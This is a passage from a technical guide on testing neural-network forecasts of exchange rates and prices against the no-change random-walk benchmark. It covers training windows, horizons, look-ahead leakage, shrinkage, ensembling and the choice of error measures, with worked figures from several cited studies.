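5. Move the origin forward one month, add the newest observation, refit the network and forecast again.
6. Repeat to the end of the sample, and only then compare the errors.

Filippou, Rapach and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Fundamentals and Short-Run Exchange Rate Prediction*, followed this design for one-month changes in ten currencies against the dollar. They fitted the first models on data from January 1985 to December 1994 and forecast January 1995, then added January's data, refitted and forecast February. By September 2020 they had 309 forecasts for each of nine currencies. The euro has only 248, because a currency needed twelve months of data before it entered the models. They also trained on the mark, the lira, the French franc and the Dutch guilder, but left them out of the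 main evaluation because each had only 48 forecasts before the euro replaced it, which was too few.

The first step includes stating the exact dates that the target covers. *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the monthly average of the Canadian dollar's rate against the US dollar over 18 test months ending in May 2026. Its daily data stop on 1 May, so the last "monthly average" is a single day's rate.

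Refitting every month takes little computation for a regression but a lot for a network. Bianchi, Büchner and Tamoni (2020), in *Bond Risk Premia with Machine Learning*, refitted monthly and needed a cluster with more than 2,300 processor cores. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* notes that users of machine learning mostly feed new data to a network without changing its weights and retrain it only periodically. Either schedule gives a fair test if the forecaster fixes it in advance. Settings can change less often than weights. In one variant, Bianchi and colleagues chose the number of layers and units again every five years.

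### How much history to train on

An expanding training window contains all the data from the start of the sample to the forecast origin. A rolling window has a constant length, say fifteen years, and drops its oldest month whenever it adds a new one. With a fixed window, the forecaster trains the network once, before the test begins, and then only supplies new inputs.

If the relation between inputs and outcomes never changes, the expanding window is best, because more data mean smaller estimation errors. If the relation does change, old data pull the estimates towards a world that no longer exists. The simplest case shows how large the change has to be. Suppose a model estimates only the average monthly change of a series, and that this average shifted by δ some m months ago, in a history of T months. The expected squared error of the estimate is

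using only the months since the shift: σ²/m

using the whole history: σ²/T + δ²(T − m)²/T²

Using the whole history is better as long as δ² is below σ²T/(m(T − m)). With σ = 3% a month, 30 years of data and a shift five years ago, the break-even shift is 0.42% a month, so a currency's drift would have to change by about 5% a year before dropping the older 25 years improved the forecast. A network has many more parameters to estimate than a single average, so a short window usually hurts its forecasts more.

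A rolling window suits a long series whose behaviour has changed permanently, such as the exchange rate of a currency that left a peg. An expanding window suits short series and gradual or small changes. A fixed window makes sense when training takes a lot of computation or the test is short, but the network's weights become outdated, and a break early in the test can make every later forecast worse. For short series, *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* also suggests starting with an expanding window and switching to a rolling one once enough data have accumulated.

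Choosing between a rolling and an expanding window can be hard. Agyekum and colleagues detected four breaks in Canadian data from January 2017 to May 2026, which leaves about 23 months per regime. Their models use fourteen inputs, too many to estimate from a rolling window short enough to stay inside one regime, so they used an expanding window. Picking a window to match breaks dated with the whole sample would use later information. It is safer to choose the window length on the validation period, like any other setting.

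### Direct and repeated forecasts

A forecaster can get a twelve-month forecast from monthly data in two main ways. In the direct method, the forecaster trains a separate network for each horizon to predict the whole change over six or twelve months. In the recursive, or iterated, method, the forecaster uses a single network to forecast one month ahead, feeds that forecast back in as if it were data, and repeats until reaching the horizon.

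*A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework for Emission Prediction, Forecasting, and Control* (2026), which deals with cement works, gives a general approximation for the error of the repeated method after h steps:

error(h) ≈ Σ ε(i) · J(i+1) · J(i+2) · … · J(h), summed over i = 1 to h

Here ε(i) is the error the one-step forecast makes at step i, and J is the sensitivity of the forecast to its input. For the no-change forecast, J is 1, so the errors add up and the RMSE of a random walk grows with √h. Early errors fade if J is below 1 and multiply if it stays above 1.

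When a network forecasts changes, its error builds up more slowly than the geometric growth that *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) gives as a reason for avoiding the repeated method. *Leaky-integrator reconstruction* (2026) measured the growth for several kinds of network on sixteen datasets. When the networks forecast changes and the program summed them, the error grew with the number of steps to the power 0.44, against 0.41 for the random walk benchmark, so most of the build-up is noise that no method could remove.

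The avoidable part comes from small systematic errors. Suppose a series is a driftless random walk with a monthly σ of 3%, and a network's one-month forecast is always 0.25% too high. Iterating the forecast over h months increases the bias to 0.25% × h, while the standard deviation of the noise grows only to 3% × √h.

| Horizon | Accumulated bias | No-change RMSE | RMSE ratio of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
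| 1 month | 0.25% | 3.0% | 1.003 |
| 6 months | 1.5% | 7.3% | 1.02 |
| 12 months | 3.0% | 10.4% | 1.04 |

A forecaster who checked only the one-month errors would never notice the problem.

A network that forecasts the level of a series has a related problem, which *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) explains for a regression on the last value. If the true coefficient is 1 but the estimate is 0.98, the model predicts that the series will close 2% of any gap from its average in one month, 11% in six months and 22% in twelve. For a currency 20% above its average, it forecasts falls of 0.4%, 2.3% and 4.3% over those periods, although the rate is as likely to rise as to fall.

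Non-linear models have a further bias. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a large survey of the field, their repeated forecasts remain biased however much data the forecaster has, because the method feeds in one average value in place of the range of possible values. Suppose a currency is at the upper edge of the band inside which shipping goods does not pay, and that outside the band trade closes a fifth of the excess each month. The model forecasts no change for next month, and feeding that value back gives no change for the month after. But the rate has an even chance of ending the first month above the edge. The average excess, counting the other cases as zero, is 1.2% when σ = 3%, so the expected fall in the second month is about 0.24%. *Time Series Forecasting With Deep Learning* (2020) describes a remedy, which is to draw many random paths from the model, feed each one forward separately,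 and average the results. This works only if the model also describes the spread of its errors.

The direct method avoids these problems and needs only inputs known at the origin, whereas a repeated forecast that uses interest rates also needs forecasts of those rates. The direct method's weakness is that it has little data to learn from, since thirty years of monthly observations contain only thirty non-overlapping twelve-month changes. A correctly specified one-step model makes better use of the data, and the repeated method sometimes wins in practice. For sparse weekly counts such as disease cases, *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) found that a direct version of its network did worse at every horizon, though those series are far from random walks. For a price or an exchange rate at six and twelve months, the direct method is the safer starting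 point, and the forecaster can use the validation period to choose between the two.

### The gap that long horizons require

At a twelve-month horizon, a forecaster in December 1994 does not yet know how a forecast made in January 1994 will turn out. The last origin with a known outcome is December 1993. The training data therefore have to stop a year before the present, and the same rule applies between training and validation. With inputs from January 1985, month-end values and 24 validation months, the division for the first test forecast looks like this:

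| Use | Forecast origins | Outcomes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Jan 1985 – Jan 1991 | Jan 1986 – Jan 1992 | 73 |
| Left out | Feb 1991 – Dec 1991 | Feb 1992 – Dec 1992 | 11 |
| Validation | Jan 1992 – Dec 1993 | Jan 1993 – Dec 1994 | 24 |
| Outcome unknown | Jan 1994 – Nov 1994 | Jan 1995 – Nov 1995 | 11 |
| Test | Dec 1994 | Dec 1995 | 1 |

The first validation forecast starts in January 1992, so training can use only outcomes up to that month. Once the forecaster has chosen the settings, the network can be refitted on all 108 origins from January 1985 to December 1993, because their outcomes are known by the end of 1994. The January 1994 origin can be added a month later. In general, h − 1 origins fall between the last training origin and the forecast origin, which means eleven at a horizon of twelve months, five at six months and none at one month.

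Without the gap, a random walk can look highly predictable. The change from December 1994 to December 1995 shares eleven of its twelve months with the change from November 1994 to November 1995, so the correlation between them is 11/12. A forecaster who knew the second change could explain 84% of the variance of the first.

This happened in a prominent study by Bianchi and colleagues, who forecast one-year returns on US government bonds in excess of the one-year interest rate. They at first reported an out-of-sample R² of 12% to 17% for random forests against the historical average. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which forecasts by looking up past months with similar conditions and averaging what followed. Interest rates change little from month to month, so the most similar month is often the previous one, whose outcome is nearly the same as the one being forecast.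 In *Corrigendum*, Bianchi, Büchner and colleagues (2021) removed the information that was not available at the forecast date. They report that R² fell, but that the predictability found by neural networks remained significant. Hoogteijling (2020), a co-author of the correction, reports in *Forecasting Bond Risk Premia with Machine Learning* that the forests' R² turned negative when the forests used interest rates alone. Hoogteijling also recommends dropping the eleven observations between training and validation, because otherwise the forecaster may choose settings that suit a network with too much information.

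The same overlap rules out shuffling the months at random into training and validation groups, a common method elsewhere in machine learning. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* defends shuffling for models that use only a series' own past, provided their errors are uncorrelated, but twelve-month forecasts made every month have correlated errors.

### How later information gets in

Two checks catch many leaks. The first is to pick an origin, delete all later data, rerun the whole program with the same random starting weights and compare the forecast with the original. The two forecasts should be identical. The second is to run the program on simulated random walks. On average the network should not beat the no-change forecast, and if it does, future data is leaking into the forecasts.

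Scaling is the most common way for information about the test period to leak into a network's forecasts. Networks train better when their inputs have similar sizes, so forecasters subtract each input's average and divide by its standard deviation, or rescale it to between 0 and 1. The leak occurs when they calculate the scaling figures from the whole sample. For example, a yen rate scaled to 1 over the full sample is at its highest point and cannot go higher within that sample. If a network predicts turning points well near the sample's extremes, this leak may be the reason. Filippou and colleagues avoided it by recalculating the averages and standard deviations at every forecast origin.

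Smoothing can leak far more. A centred three-month average for June includes July's value, so a network that also has the May and June values can recover July's exactly by subtraction. Its forecasts are then excellent one month ahead but ordinary at longer horizons, which the average doesn't cover.

Signal decomposition can also leak future data into the test. Methods such as empirical mode decomposition and wavelets split a series into slow and fast components, and the network forecasts each one. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) lists many published studies that decomposed the entire series before dividing it into training and test data. Each new observation changes the earlier values of the components, so components computed from the whole series contain information from the test period. A researcher can check for this by decomposing the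 data up to June, then up to July, and comparing the two sets of values for June. Another sign is that a method works on the test set but fails as soon as the series continues past it.

One remedy is to decompose each input window separately, using only the data inside it, as *VMDNet* (2025) does for electricity demand. *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021) instead decomposes the history up to the forecast origin and gives the network only the latest points of each component. It also describes padding, which extends the series with a simple forecast before decomposing it.

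Economic statistics leak through revision and delay. Agencies publish employment or output a month or two late and then correct the figures, sometimes years afterwards. A database downloaded today therefore holds numbers that nobody had at the forecast date. Real-time data avoid this by using a vintage, the data set as it stood on a particular day. Hoogteijling ran the same networks on interest rates and 128 economic variables in both forms. The out-of-sample R² against the historical average was:

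| Government bond | Final, revised data | Real-time data |
|---|---|---|
| 2-year | 2.0% | −13.2% |
| 5-year | 15.4% | 6.7% |
| 10-year | 20.9% | 17.1% |
| Portfolio of six maturities in equal shares | 16.8% | 9.0% |

Vintages of this database begin only in August 1999. For earlier origins, Hoogteijling used the August 1999 edition and allowed for the publication delay, so some revisions remain even in the last column. The effect of revisions depends on the inputs. In a follow-up study, *Forecasting Bond Risk Premia using Stationary Yield Factors*, Hoogteijling, Martens and van der Wel (2022) found a much smaller difference when regressions relied mostly on interest rates and prices, several of which are known immediately. If a gain comes mainly from employment or output data and disappears when vintages are used, it is probably a product of revision.

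Publication delays can also leak future information into a forecast, even when the data are never revised. A forecast made in December cannot use that month's consumer prices if the agency publishes them in January, although the spreadsheet puts them in the December row. Writing the publication date beside every input makes this error quick to spot.

The simulated random walks will reveal the effect of choosing settings on test error only if the simulation repeats the whole search. Suppose a forecaster tries twenty useless settings, and each produces forecasts whose variance is 1% of the variance of the actual changes. Over 309 one-month forecasts, each setting has an expected R² of −1%, with a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the twenty sets of forecasts are unrelated, the best will have an R² of about +1.1% on average. Filippou and colleagues regard values above 1% as sizable for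 monthly exchange rates. Using test error to decide when to stop training creates the same risk. Forecasters usually stop when the validation error stops improving, but a program that monitors the test error instead will stop where that error happens to be lowest. Warning signs are a test error clearly better than the validation error, or a long list of settings with no validation period. The only conclusive check is to test the forecasts on data that arrived after the search ended.

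A network that trains on many series can learn about one series' future from another. If the training data for the yen run to 2010 and the test for the pound starts in 2007, the network trains on yen data from the financial crisis and is then tested on the pound over the same period. All series need the same cut-off date, and any public data used to pretrain the network need a cut-off date too.

### How much evidence the test contains

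The 309 test months of Filippou and colleagues would give the following numbers of forecasts at each horizon:

| Horizon | Forecasts made every month | Separate spans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 309 | 309 |
| 6 months | 304 | 51 |
| 12 months | 298 | 25 |

The first twelve-month outcome arrives in December 1995, which removes eleven forecasts and leaves 298. These overlap, as Meese and Rogoff's twelve-month forecasts did, so any significance test has to allow for the overlap. The number of non-overlapping twelve-month spans, which is 20 for the euro, is a better guide to how much the test can establish than the number of forecasts. The 18 test months in the Canadian study would give seven twelve-month forecasts and one non-overlapping span.

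With an expanding window, starting the test five years earlier adds five non-overlapping twelve-month periods of evidence and leaves the training data for later forecast origins unchanged. But the added forecasts come from a network trained on very little data, so they may understate how well the same network would forecast with the data available today.

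## Building a network that can match the no-change forecast

In a clean test, a network often loses to the no-change forecast, which uses only the latest value. This is usually because the network's forecasts move too much. Splitting the forecast error into two parts shows how much movement is too much.

### The break-even condition

Write y for the change in the series between the forecast origin and the date forecast. Write μ for the change that someone who made perfect use of everything known at the origin would expect. The rest, ε = y − μ, is news. If the network forecasts a change of f, its mean squared error is

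mean of (y − f)² = mean of (f − μ)² + variance of ε

The product of the two parts averages to zero because f and μ depend only on what was known at the origin, and ε is unrelated to all of it. Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* and show that it can fail when a forecast contains later information, because the forecast can then be correlated with ε. Kuan and Liu (1993), in *Forecasting Exchange Rates Using Feedforward and Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the same split to justify training on squared errors, since the network that minimises them is closest to μ.

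The no-change forecast has f = 0, so its first term is the mean of μ². The network therefore has the smaller error only if

mean of (f − μ)² < mean of μ²

For a series without drift, μ averages zero, so the right-hand side is the variance of the expected change. The network's forecasts have to be closer to the true expected change than zero is.

If monthly changes have a standard deviation of 3%, their variance is 9 squared percentage points. If 1% of that variance is predictable, μ has a variance of 0.09 and a standard deviation of only 0.3%.

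| Network's typical distance from μ | Out-of-sample R² | RMSE ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.995 |
| 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.997 |
| 0.3% | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.5% | −1.8% | 1.009 |
| 1.0% | −10.1% | 1.049 |

A forecast that is typically 1% away from μ does much worse than the no-change forecast, even though 1% seems small for a currency that moves by 3% a month.

Wan and colleagues also show that when a forecast is optimally scaled, its standard deviation divided by that of the outcomes equals the correlation between the two. If 1% of the variance is predictable, that correlation cannot exceed 0.1, so even the best possible forecast varies only a tenth as much as the outcomes and looks almost flat on a chart. Researchers can therefore check a network's scaling before scoring its forecasts. If the forecasts vary 30% as much as the actual changes, the scaling is right only if their correlation with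 the outcomes is 0.3. That would mean an R² of 9%, which is hard to believe for a monthly exchange rate.

A network that has memorised its training data is at the other extreme. In effect, it finds the most similar past episode and repeats what followed. If changes are pure noise, that past outcome is another random draw, and its variance adds to the variance of the news. Andreoletti (2026), in *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series*, proves that the mean squared error of such a forecast is at least twice the variance of the news, which is an RMSE ratio of at least 1.41.

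Andreoletti then trained PatchTST, a transformer that reads the past in short segments, on euro/dollar rates recorded every 30 seconds. It trained on 811 days and forecast the next 30 values on 233 test days. It was compared with a one-parameter model that multiplies the last rate by a constant and so is nearly the no-change forecast. The network's mean squared error was 1.71 times as large (the article's text gives "nearly three times", which contradicts its own ratio), and it did worse on about 92% of the days. If nothing in those rates was predictable, the network's forecasts differed from the last known rate by about 84% as much as the actual rates did. Larger versions did even worse in preliminary runs.

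### How many observations a regression needs

For a linear regression, the distance from μ comes mostly from errors in the estimated coefficients. The rough rule that this noise is k/T, the number of coefficients over the number of observations, becomes slightly more exact if the denominator is T − k. When no observation has an unusually large influence on the fit, the break-even sample size is then

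T = k / R²

where R² is the share of the variance that the true coefficients would explain. At 1% predictability, seventy predictors need 7,000 independent observations, or 583 years of monthly data.

*Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) derives a similar condition for regressions that include a constant and are scored against the sample mean. The condition requires about 7,200 observations for the same case. It also accounts for observations with unequal influence, which make the estimates noisier. In Tipton's example with 100 observations and ten predictors, skewed predictors cut the efficiency of the design to about 0.75 on average. If efficiency were the same with seventy predictors, the requirement would rise to about 9,500. Financial predictors are often skewed because volatility in a few crisis months is many times its normal level.

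These losses also arise when changes are unpredictable. *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference* (Clark and West, 2005) shows that a regression's squared error in a finite test will then, on average, exceed that of the no-change forecast, because the regression estimates coefficients whose true value is zero.

Filippou and colleagues used seventy predictors. They took ten characteristics of each country, such as inflation and interest rates relative to the United States, and added the products of each with six global variables, such as currency-market volatility. Ordinary least squares produced an out-of-sample R² of −8.74% across ten currencies. By the formula, a loss of that size corresponds to fewer than 900 independent observations. The regression pooled many currencies, so it had about 1,550 monthly changes at the first forecast and about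 4,800 at the last. But the dollar is on one side of every rate, so the currencies move together, and a few turbulent months probably had a large influence on the fit.

Forecasting over a longer horizon does not reduce the amount of data needed. In the most favourable case, an expected change of 0.3% a month would persist for a whole year. The expected twelve-month change would then have a standard deviation of 3.6%, and the predictable share would rise from 1% to 11%. But seventy predictors at 11% need about 650 separate twelve-month spans, or 650 years of data. If the signal fades within the year, even more data is needed.

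### Forecasting the change instead of the level

The first design choice is the training target. If a network forecasts the change, an output of zero is the no-change forecast, so penalties that pull its weights towards zero also pull it towards the benchmark. A network that forecasts the level has to learn from noisy data that the best forecast is roughly its latest input, and every small error in that relation adds to the forecast's distance from μ. For example, with a coefficient of 0.98 instead of 1, the network would wrongly forecast a 0.4% fall for a currency 20% above its average. That exceeds the 0.3% break-even distance, though the network's fit to the price level would still look excellent.

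The problem gets worse outside the range of the training data. Kuan and Liu used units with an S-shaped curve, which flattens for large inputs. If a network of such units were trained on exchange-rate levels while the yen traded between 100 and 130 to the dollar, it would tend to forecast a return to that range when the yen reached 160. Kuan and Liu avoided this by training on changes in the logarithm of the rate.

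Modelling only changes can discard useful information in the level. For example, a currency far from the rate that equalises prices between two countries may tend to drift back towards it. Supplying the gap between the two rates as an input, while keeping the change as the target, preserves this information. A forecaster who wants to keep a network designed for levels can get the same benefit by adding its output to the last observed value.

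Filippou and colleagues went further, standardising every predictor to average zero and removing all the constants from the network, so that average inputs produce a forecast of exactly zero. This rules out a drift, which does little harm for currencies. An earlier version of the study, *Exchange Rate Prediction with Machine Learning and a Smart Carry Trade Portfolio* (Filippou, Rapach and colleagues, 2021), found no significant average change in any of fourteen exchange rates. For a share index, the natural centre is the historical average return, although estimating it adds some noise. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) therefore used a forecast of zero as its main benchmark for share returns.

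Removing the constants limits what the network can learn. Its units pass positive sums on unchanged and multiply negative sums by 0.01, so without constants, doubling all the inputs doubles the forecast. When the other inputs are at their averages, the response to any one input is therefore a straight line on each side of zero. The network cannot learn the flat band around fair value that shipping costs would produce. Keeping the constants and subtracting the network's output at average inputs from every forecast lets the network learn this band and still forecast no change at average inputs.

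### Fewer weights and smaller weights

A smaller network has fewer weights to estimate. Kuan and Liu tried two to six hidden units with one to six past daily changes as inputs, so their simplest kind of network had between 7 and 49 weights. They estimated these on 1,094 to 1,194 observations. If estimating each weight adds as much forecast error as estimating a regression coefficient, which is only a rough guide for networks, the largest version matches the no-change forecast when about 4% of the variance is predictable, and the smallest when about 0.6% is.

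A small network cannot represent some functions. A function that is flat in the middle and slopes on either side needs only two hidden units, so a handful is enough for one such relation. More complicated interactions between several inputs need more units.

Filippou and colleagues used four layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units. This network is small by current standards, but with seventy inputs it still has 1,290 weights. If 1% of the variation were predictable, a regression with as many coefficients would need 129,000 observations to match the no-change forecast, yet the network had a positive out-of-sample R². Most of the noise reduction must therefore have come from limits on the size of the weights.

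Ridge regression is the simplest such limit. It adds κ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the squared errors that the fit minimises, so large coefficients have to earn their place. If there is no reason to expect any predictor to matter more than another, the best penalty according to Tipton is

κ = k(1 − R²) / R²

For seventy standardised predictors and 1% predictability, κ is 6,930. When the predictors are uncorrelated, ridge multiplies each least-squares coefficient by T/(T + κ). With 35 years of monthly data this factor is 0.06, so the penalty removes 94% of every coefficient. It raises the expected R² from about −19% to about +0.06%. The penalty therefore nearly guarantees that the regression will match the no-change forecast, but beating that forecast by much would require more data.

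A lasso penalty uses the sum of the absolute coefficients instead and sets many of them to exactly zero. The elastic net combines the two penalties. On the exchange-rate data, it turned the least-squares loss of 8.74% into a gain of 1.51% and beat ridge. When fitted to the full sample, it kept ten of the seventy predictors, which suggests that a few predictors contained most of the signal. However, this kind of penalty can drop predictors whose effects are real but weak.

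The same penalties work on a network's weights. Filippou and colleagues added dropout, which leaves out a random selection of units at each training step so that the forecast does not depend on a few of them. Early stopping, which ends training before the network fully fits the training data, has a similar effect to a ridge penalty because the weights have less time to move away from their starting values. It works best if the output layer's weights start at zero, because the untrained network then produces the no-change forecast and training moves it away only gradually. Early stopping misses relations that the network learns slowly.

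A validation period gives less guidance on how strong the penalty should be than forecasters tend to assume. For a forecast with a standard deviation of 0.3%, the R² measured over 24 months has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a true gain of 1% from a loss of 3%. Too strong a penalty loses at most the small gain that was available, but too weak a penalty can lose many times as much. If several settings have similar validation errors, the most heavily penalised is therefore the safest choice. In Tipton's simulations, too strong a penalty did more damage, but at least 10% of the variance in those simulations was predictable.

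One line of research seems to contradict the advice to keep models small. *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023) forecasts the annual return on American shares above the safe interest rate from 1960 to 2024, using 15 economic predictors and only 20 years of data for each fit. It adds columns of random numbers until the model has 1,000 predictors, then averages the forecasts over 50 such sets. The averaged forecasts had an R² of +1.81% against the historical average, compared with −14.49% for the lasso and −11.92% for ridge.

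The random columns work because they act as a penalty. A model with far more predictors than observations can fit the data in infinitely many ways. If we choose the solution with the smallest coefficients, the random columns absorb most of the noise, and the real predictors end up with roughly the coefficients of a ridge regression with κ = 985. For uncorrelated predictors and 20 observations, this shrinks each least-squares coefficient to 2% of its size. The ordinary ridge regression probably failed because cross-validation on 20 observations chose too weak a penalty. A very large network is not automatically a bad forecaster, because what matters is how far its forecasts can move, and the number of weights is a poor measure of that. But the method doesn't always win, and Filippou and colleagues found that a related model, a very wide network with random weights in its hidden layer, was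 less accurate than their small trained network.

### Pooling several series

Another way to reduce noise is to fit one set of weights to many series, so that the forecasts for each series use data from all of them. However, the shared weights do not account for real differences between the series.

Suppose that the effect of a standardised predictor varies across currencies with a standard deviation of τ, and that each currency has T months of data. An estimate from one currency alone has an error variance of σ²/T. The pooled estimate has less noise but misses each currency's own deviation from the average. If the currencies' shocks are independent, pooling gives the smaller error on average whenever

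τ < σ/√T

With σ = 3% and 30 years of data, the limit is 0.16%. A single predictor that explained 1% of the variance would have an effect of 0.3%. Pooling would therefore be about as good as separate estimates even if the effects differed across currencies by half their average size.

Pooling helps less when the currencies' shocks are correlated. For a predictor that has the same value for every currency, such as global volatility, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the limit to 0.11%. Ten such currencies provide as much information about that predictor's average effect as 1.8 independent ones.

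In the data of Filippou and colleagues, models fitted to each country separately were nearly always much less accurate than the pooled ones. But there are signs that the currencies do differ. For every currency except the yen, the elastic net improved more on the no-change forecast when currency markets were volatile. When they added the prices of each country's commodity exports as a predictor, the results were positive for Australia, New Zealand, Sweden and Norway. For Japan, which is not a commodity exporter, the elastic net, the network and their average were all less accurate than the no-change forecast. A pooled model can treat Japan differently only if its inputs distinguish Japan from other countries.

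As a compromise, the forecaster can start from the pooled estimate and move part of the way towards each currency's own estimate. With independent shocks and many currencies, the best fraction of the distance to move is τ²/(τ² + σ²/T), which is 29% for τ = 0.1% and 30 years of data. In a network, the forecaster can do this by adding an input that identifies the series and putting a heavy penalty on its weights. The method depends on τ, which is hard to estimate from ten currencies.

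### Averaging networks and scaling down the output

Training starts from random weights, and two runs on the same data end with different forecasts. The difference between them is pure noise, and averaging removes part of it. If each network's distance from μ has a mean square of d², and the errors of any two networks have a correlation of r, the average of M networks has

d² · [r + (1 − r)/M]

Averaging does not remove the error that the networks share, however many there are. It takes computing time but loses no signal, because the averaged forecast's mean squared distance from μ is never larger than the average for its members. Filippou and colleagues averaged three networks. Kuan and Liu instead drew ten random sets of starting weights and kept the one with the smallest squared error, so the forecast depends on a single start.

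Averaging different kinds of model works in the same way, and the gain is larger because their errors are less correlated. Filippou and colleagues averaged the forecasts of the network and the elastic net with equal weights and got a higher R² than with either alone. Averaging a good model with poor ones weakens its signal, but trying to identify the good model or estimate the best weights adds noise again.

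The last adjustment is to multiply the finished forecast by a factor below 1. The best factor is the covariance between forecasts and outcomes divided by the variance of the forecasts. Take the earlier currency, with a σ of 3% and 1% predictability, and a network whose forecasts are typically 0.4% away from μ. Suppose its errors are unrelated to μ and r = 0.4.

| Forecast | Expected out-of-sample R² |
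|---|---|
| One network | −0.78% |
| Average of 3 networks | −0.07% |
| Average of 10 networks | 0.18% |
| One network, output halved | 0.31% |
| Average of 10 networks, output halved | 0.55% |
| True expected change | 1.00% |

The single network's forecasts contain some real signal, but they are less accurate than the no-change forecast because they are too large. Multiplying them by 0.36 would work best, and any factor between 0 and 0.72 would beat the no-change forecast. An estimate of the factor from 24 validation months would be too imprecise to use, with a standard error of about 1.2. Fixing the factor in advance is better, and 0.5 is a reasonable choice. If the network's forecasts happened to be perfect, halving them would lose a quarter of the gain over the no-change forecast.

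Scaling the forecasts for every series by the same factor leaves their order unchanged, so an investor who buys the currencies with the highest forecasts makes the same choices. Training to minimize squared error can still give that investor a poor ranking. Wan and colleagues give an example of two series in which the squared error stays the same while the average correlation between forecasts and outcomes across the series ranges from 0.03 to 0.37. On hourly returns for 1,000 American shares, they found that networks trained on squared error produced nearly flat forecasts that ranked the shares badly. Training on the ranking alone improved the order but produced forecasts more than 20 times as variable as the returns, which would have much larger errors than the no-change forecast. Training on both objectives nearly tripled the correlation across shares and kept the forecasts about as variable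 as the returns. Because so little of the returns is predictable, forecasts that vary this much would still have a high RMSE, so a network built to rank series needs a separate scaling step before its errors are compared with those of the no-change forecast.

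## Measuring the forecast errors

The RMSE of even a well-built network usually differs from that of the no-change forecast by only about one per cent. Some popular measures can't show a difference that small, and they can make a forecast with no skill look almost perfect.

### Ratios to the no-change forecast

As before, y is the actual change in a series and f the change that the network forecasts, so the error is y − f for the network and y for the no-change forecast. For all the forecasts at one horizon,

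RMSE ratio = √[ Σ(y − f)² / Σy² ]

MAE ratio = Σ|y − f| / Σ|y|

out-of-sample R² = 1 − Σ(y − f)² / Σy² = 1 − (RMSE ratio)²

MAE is the mean absolute error, the average size of the errors regardless of sign. Both forecasts have to cover the same dates.

The RMSE ratio and the out-of-sample R² contain the same information. For example, an R² of 1.86% corresponds to an RMSE ratio of √0.9814, or about 0.991. When R² is small, the percentage reduction in RMSE is about half of R².

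Converting a network's R² against the historical average into an R² against the no-change forecast requires multiplying its 1 − R² by the historical average's own 1 − R² against the no-change forecast. In the S&P 500 figures used earlier, the historical average has an R² of 18% against the no-change forecast at twelve months. A network with an R² of 2% against the historical average therefore has an R² of 1 − 0.98 × 0.82, or about 20%, against the no-change forecast, and nearly all of that comes from the index's average rise.

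The MAE ratio can't be calculated from the other two. It equals the RMSE ratio if both sets of errors are normally distributed with mean zero, but a few large moves can make the two ratios differ. Suppose a currency moves by 1% in eleven months of the year and by 10% in the twelfth, and a network halves the random walk's error in the eleven quiet months but does no better in the twelfth. The network's MAE ratio is 0.74 and its RMSE ratio is 0.96. Reporting both ratios is an easy way to find out whether a gain comes from ordinary months.

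The errors a model is trained to minimise also affect how it ranks on each measure. Minimising squared errors pulls forecasts towards the mean of the possible outcomes, and minimising absolute errors pulls them towards the median. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* criticises studies that train only their own model on absolute errors, train its rivals on squared errors, and then rank them all by MAE.

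### Scaled errors and direction

The mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, divides a model's MAE on the test data by the average one-month change in the training data:

MASE = [ (1/N) Σ|y − f| ] / [ (1/(T − 1)) Σ|y(t) − y(t−1)| ]

where N is the number of test forecasts and T the number of training months. It has no units, so researchers use it to average over many series. However, a value below 1 does not mean that the model beat the no-change forecast on the test data. If the test period is 20% calmer than the training period, the no-change forecast itself has a MASE of 0.8 at one month. At longer horizons the scale is too small, since a random walk typically moves √12 = 3.5 times as far in a year as in a month. Dividing the model's MASE by that of the no-change forecast solves both problems, and the result is simply the MAE ratio.

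Directional accuracy is the share of forecasts in which f and y have the same sign:

directional accuracy = (number of forecasts with f · y > 0) / N

The no-change forecast predicts neither a rise nor a fall, so directional accuracy needs a different benchmark. The simplest is 50%, which is right only if rises and falls are equally common.

R² can be converted approximately to directional accuracy. If forecasts and outcomes are normal with mean zero and correlation ρ, the expected accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, and a correctly scaled forecast has an R² of ρ².

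| Out-of-sample R² | RMSE ratio | Expected directional accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.997 | 52.3% |
| 1% | 0.995 | 53.2% |
| 1.86% | 0.991 | 54.4% |
| 5% | 0.975 | 57.2% |
| 10% | 0.949 | 60.2% |

The table is useful for checking published results. If the forecasts are well scaled, a reported directional accuracy of 66% on a series without drift implies an R² of more than 20%, far more than anyone should expect for an exchange rate.

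### Why a good fit to price levels means nothing

Many papers on neural networks measure how closely forecasts match the level of a price. They often report the level R²:

level R² = 1 − Σ(Y − F)² / Σ(Y − Ȳ)²

Here Y is the actual price, F the forecast price and Ȳ the average price over the test period. The benchmark is now that average, which is a very poor forecast of a random walk because the price wanders far away from it. Over N months, a random walk's variance around its own average is about Nσ²/6, while the no-change forecast has a mean squared error of hσ². The level R² of the no-change forecast is therefore roughly

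1 − 6h/N

That is 98% for 300 monthly forecasts made one month ahead, and 99.8% for 3,000 daily forecasts made one day ahead. The value rises with the length of the test, although the forecast has no skill in either case.

In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, Sitaula and Opitz (2026) forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500 with 24 designs of recurrent network, a type that processes past data one day at a time and keeps a running summary. They trained each design 30 times and tested it on 966 days from September 2021 to July 2025.

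| Forecast | RMSE (index points) | Mean absolute percentage error | Correlation with the actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 53.16 | 0.817% | 0.9973 |
| Best network, average of 30 runs | 53.97 | 0.837% | 0.9972 |
| Best linear regression | 54.63 | 0.864% | 0.9971 |

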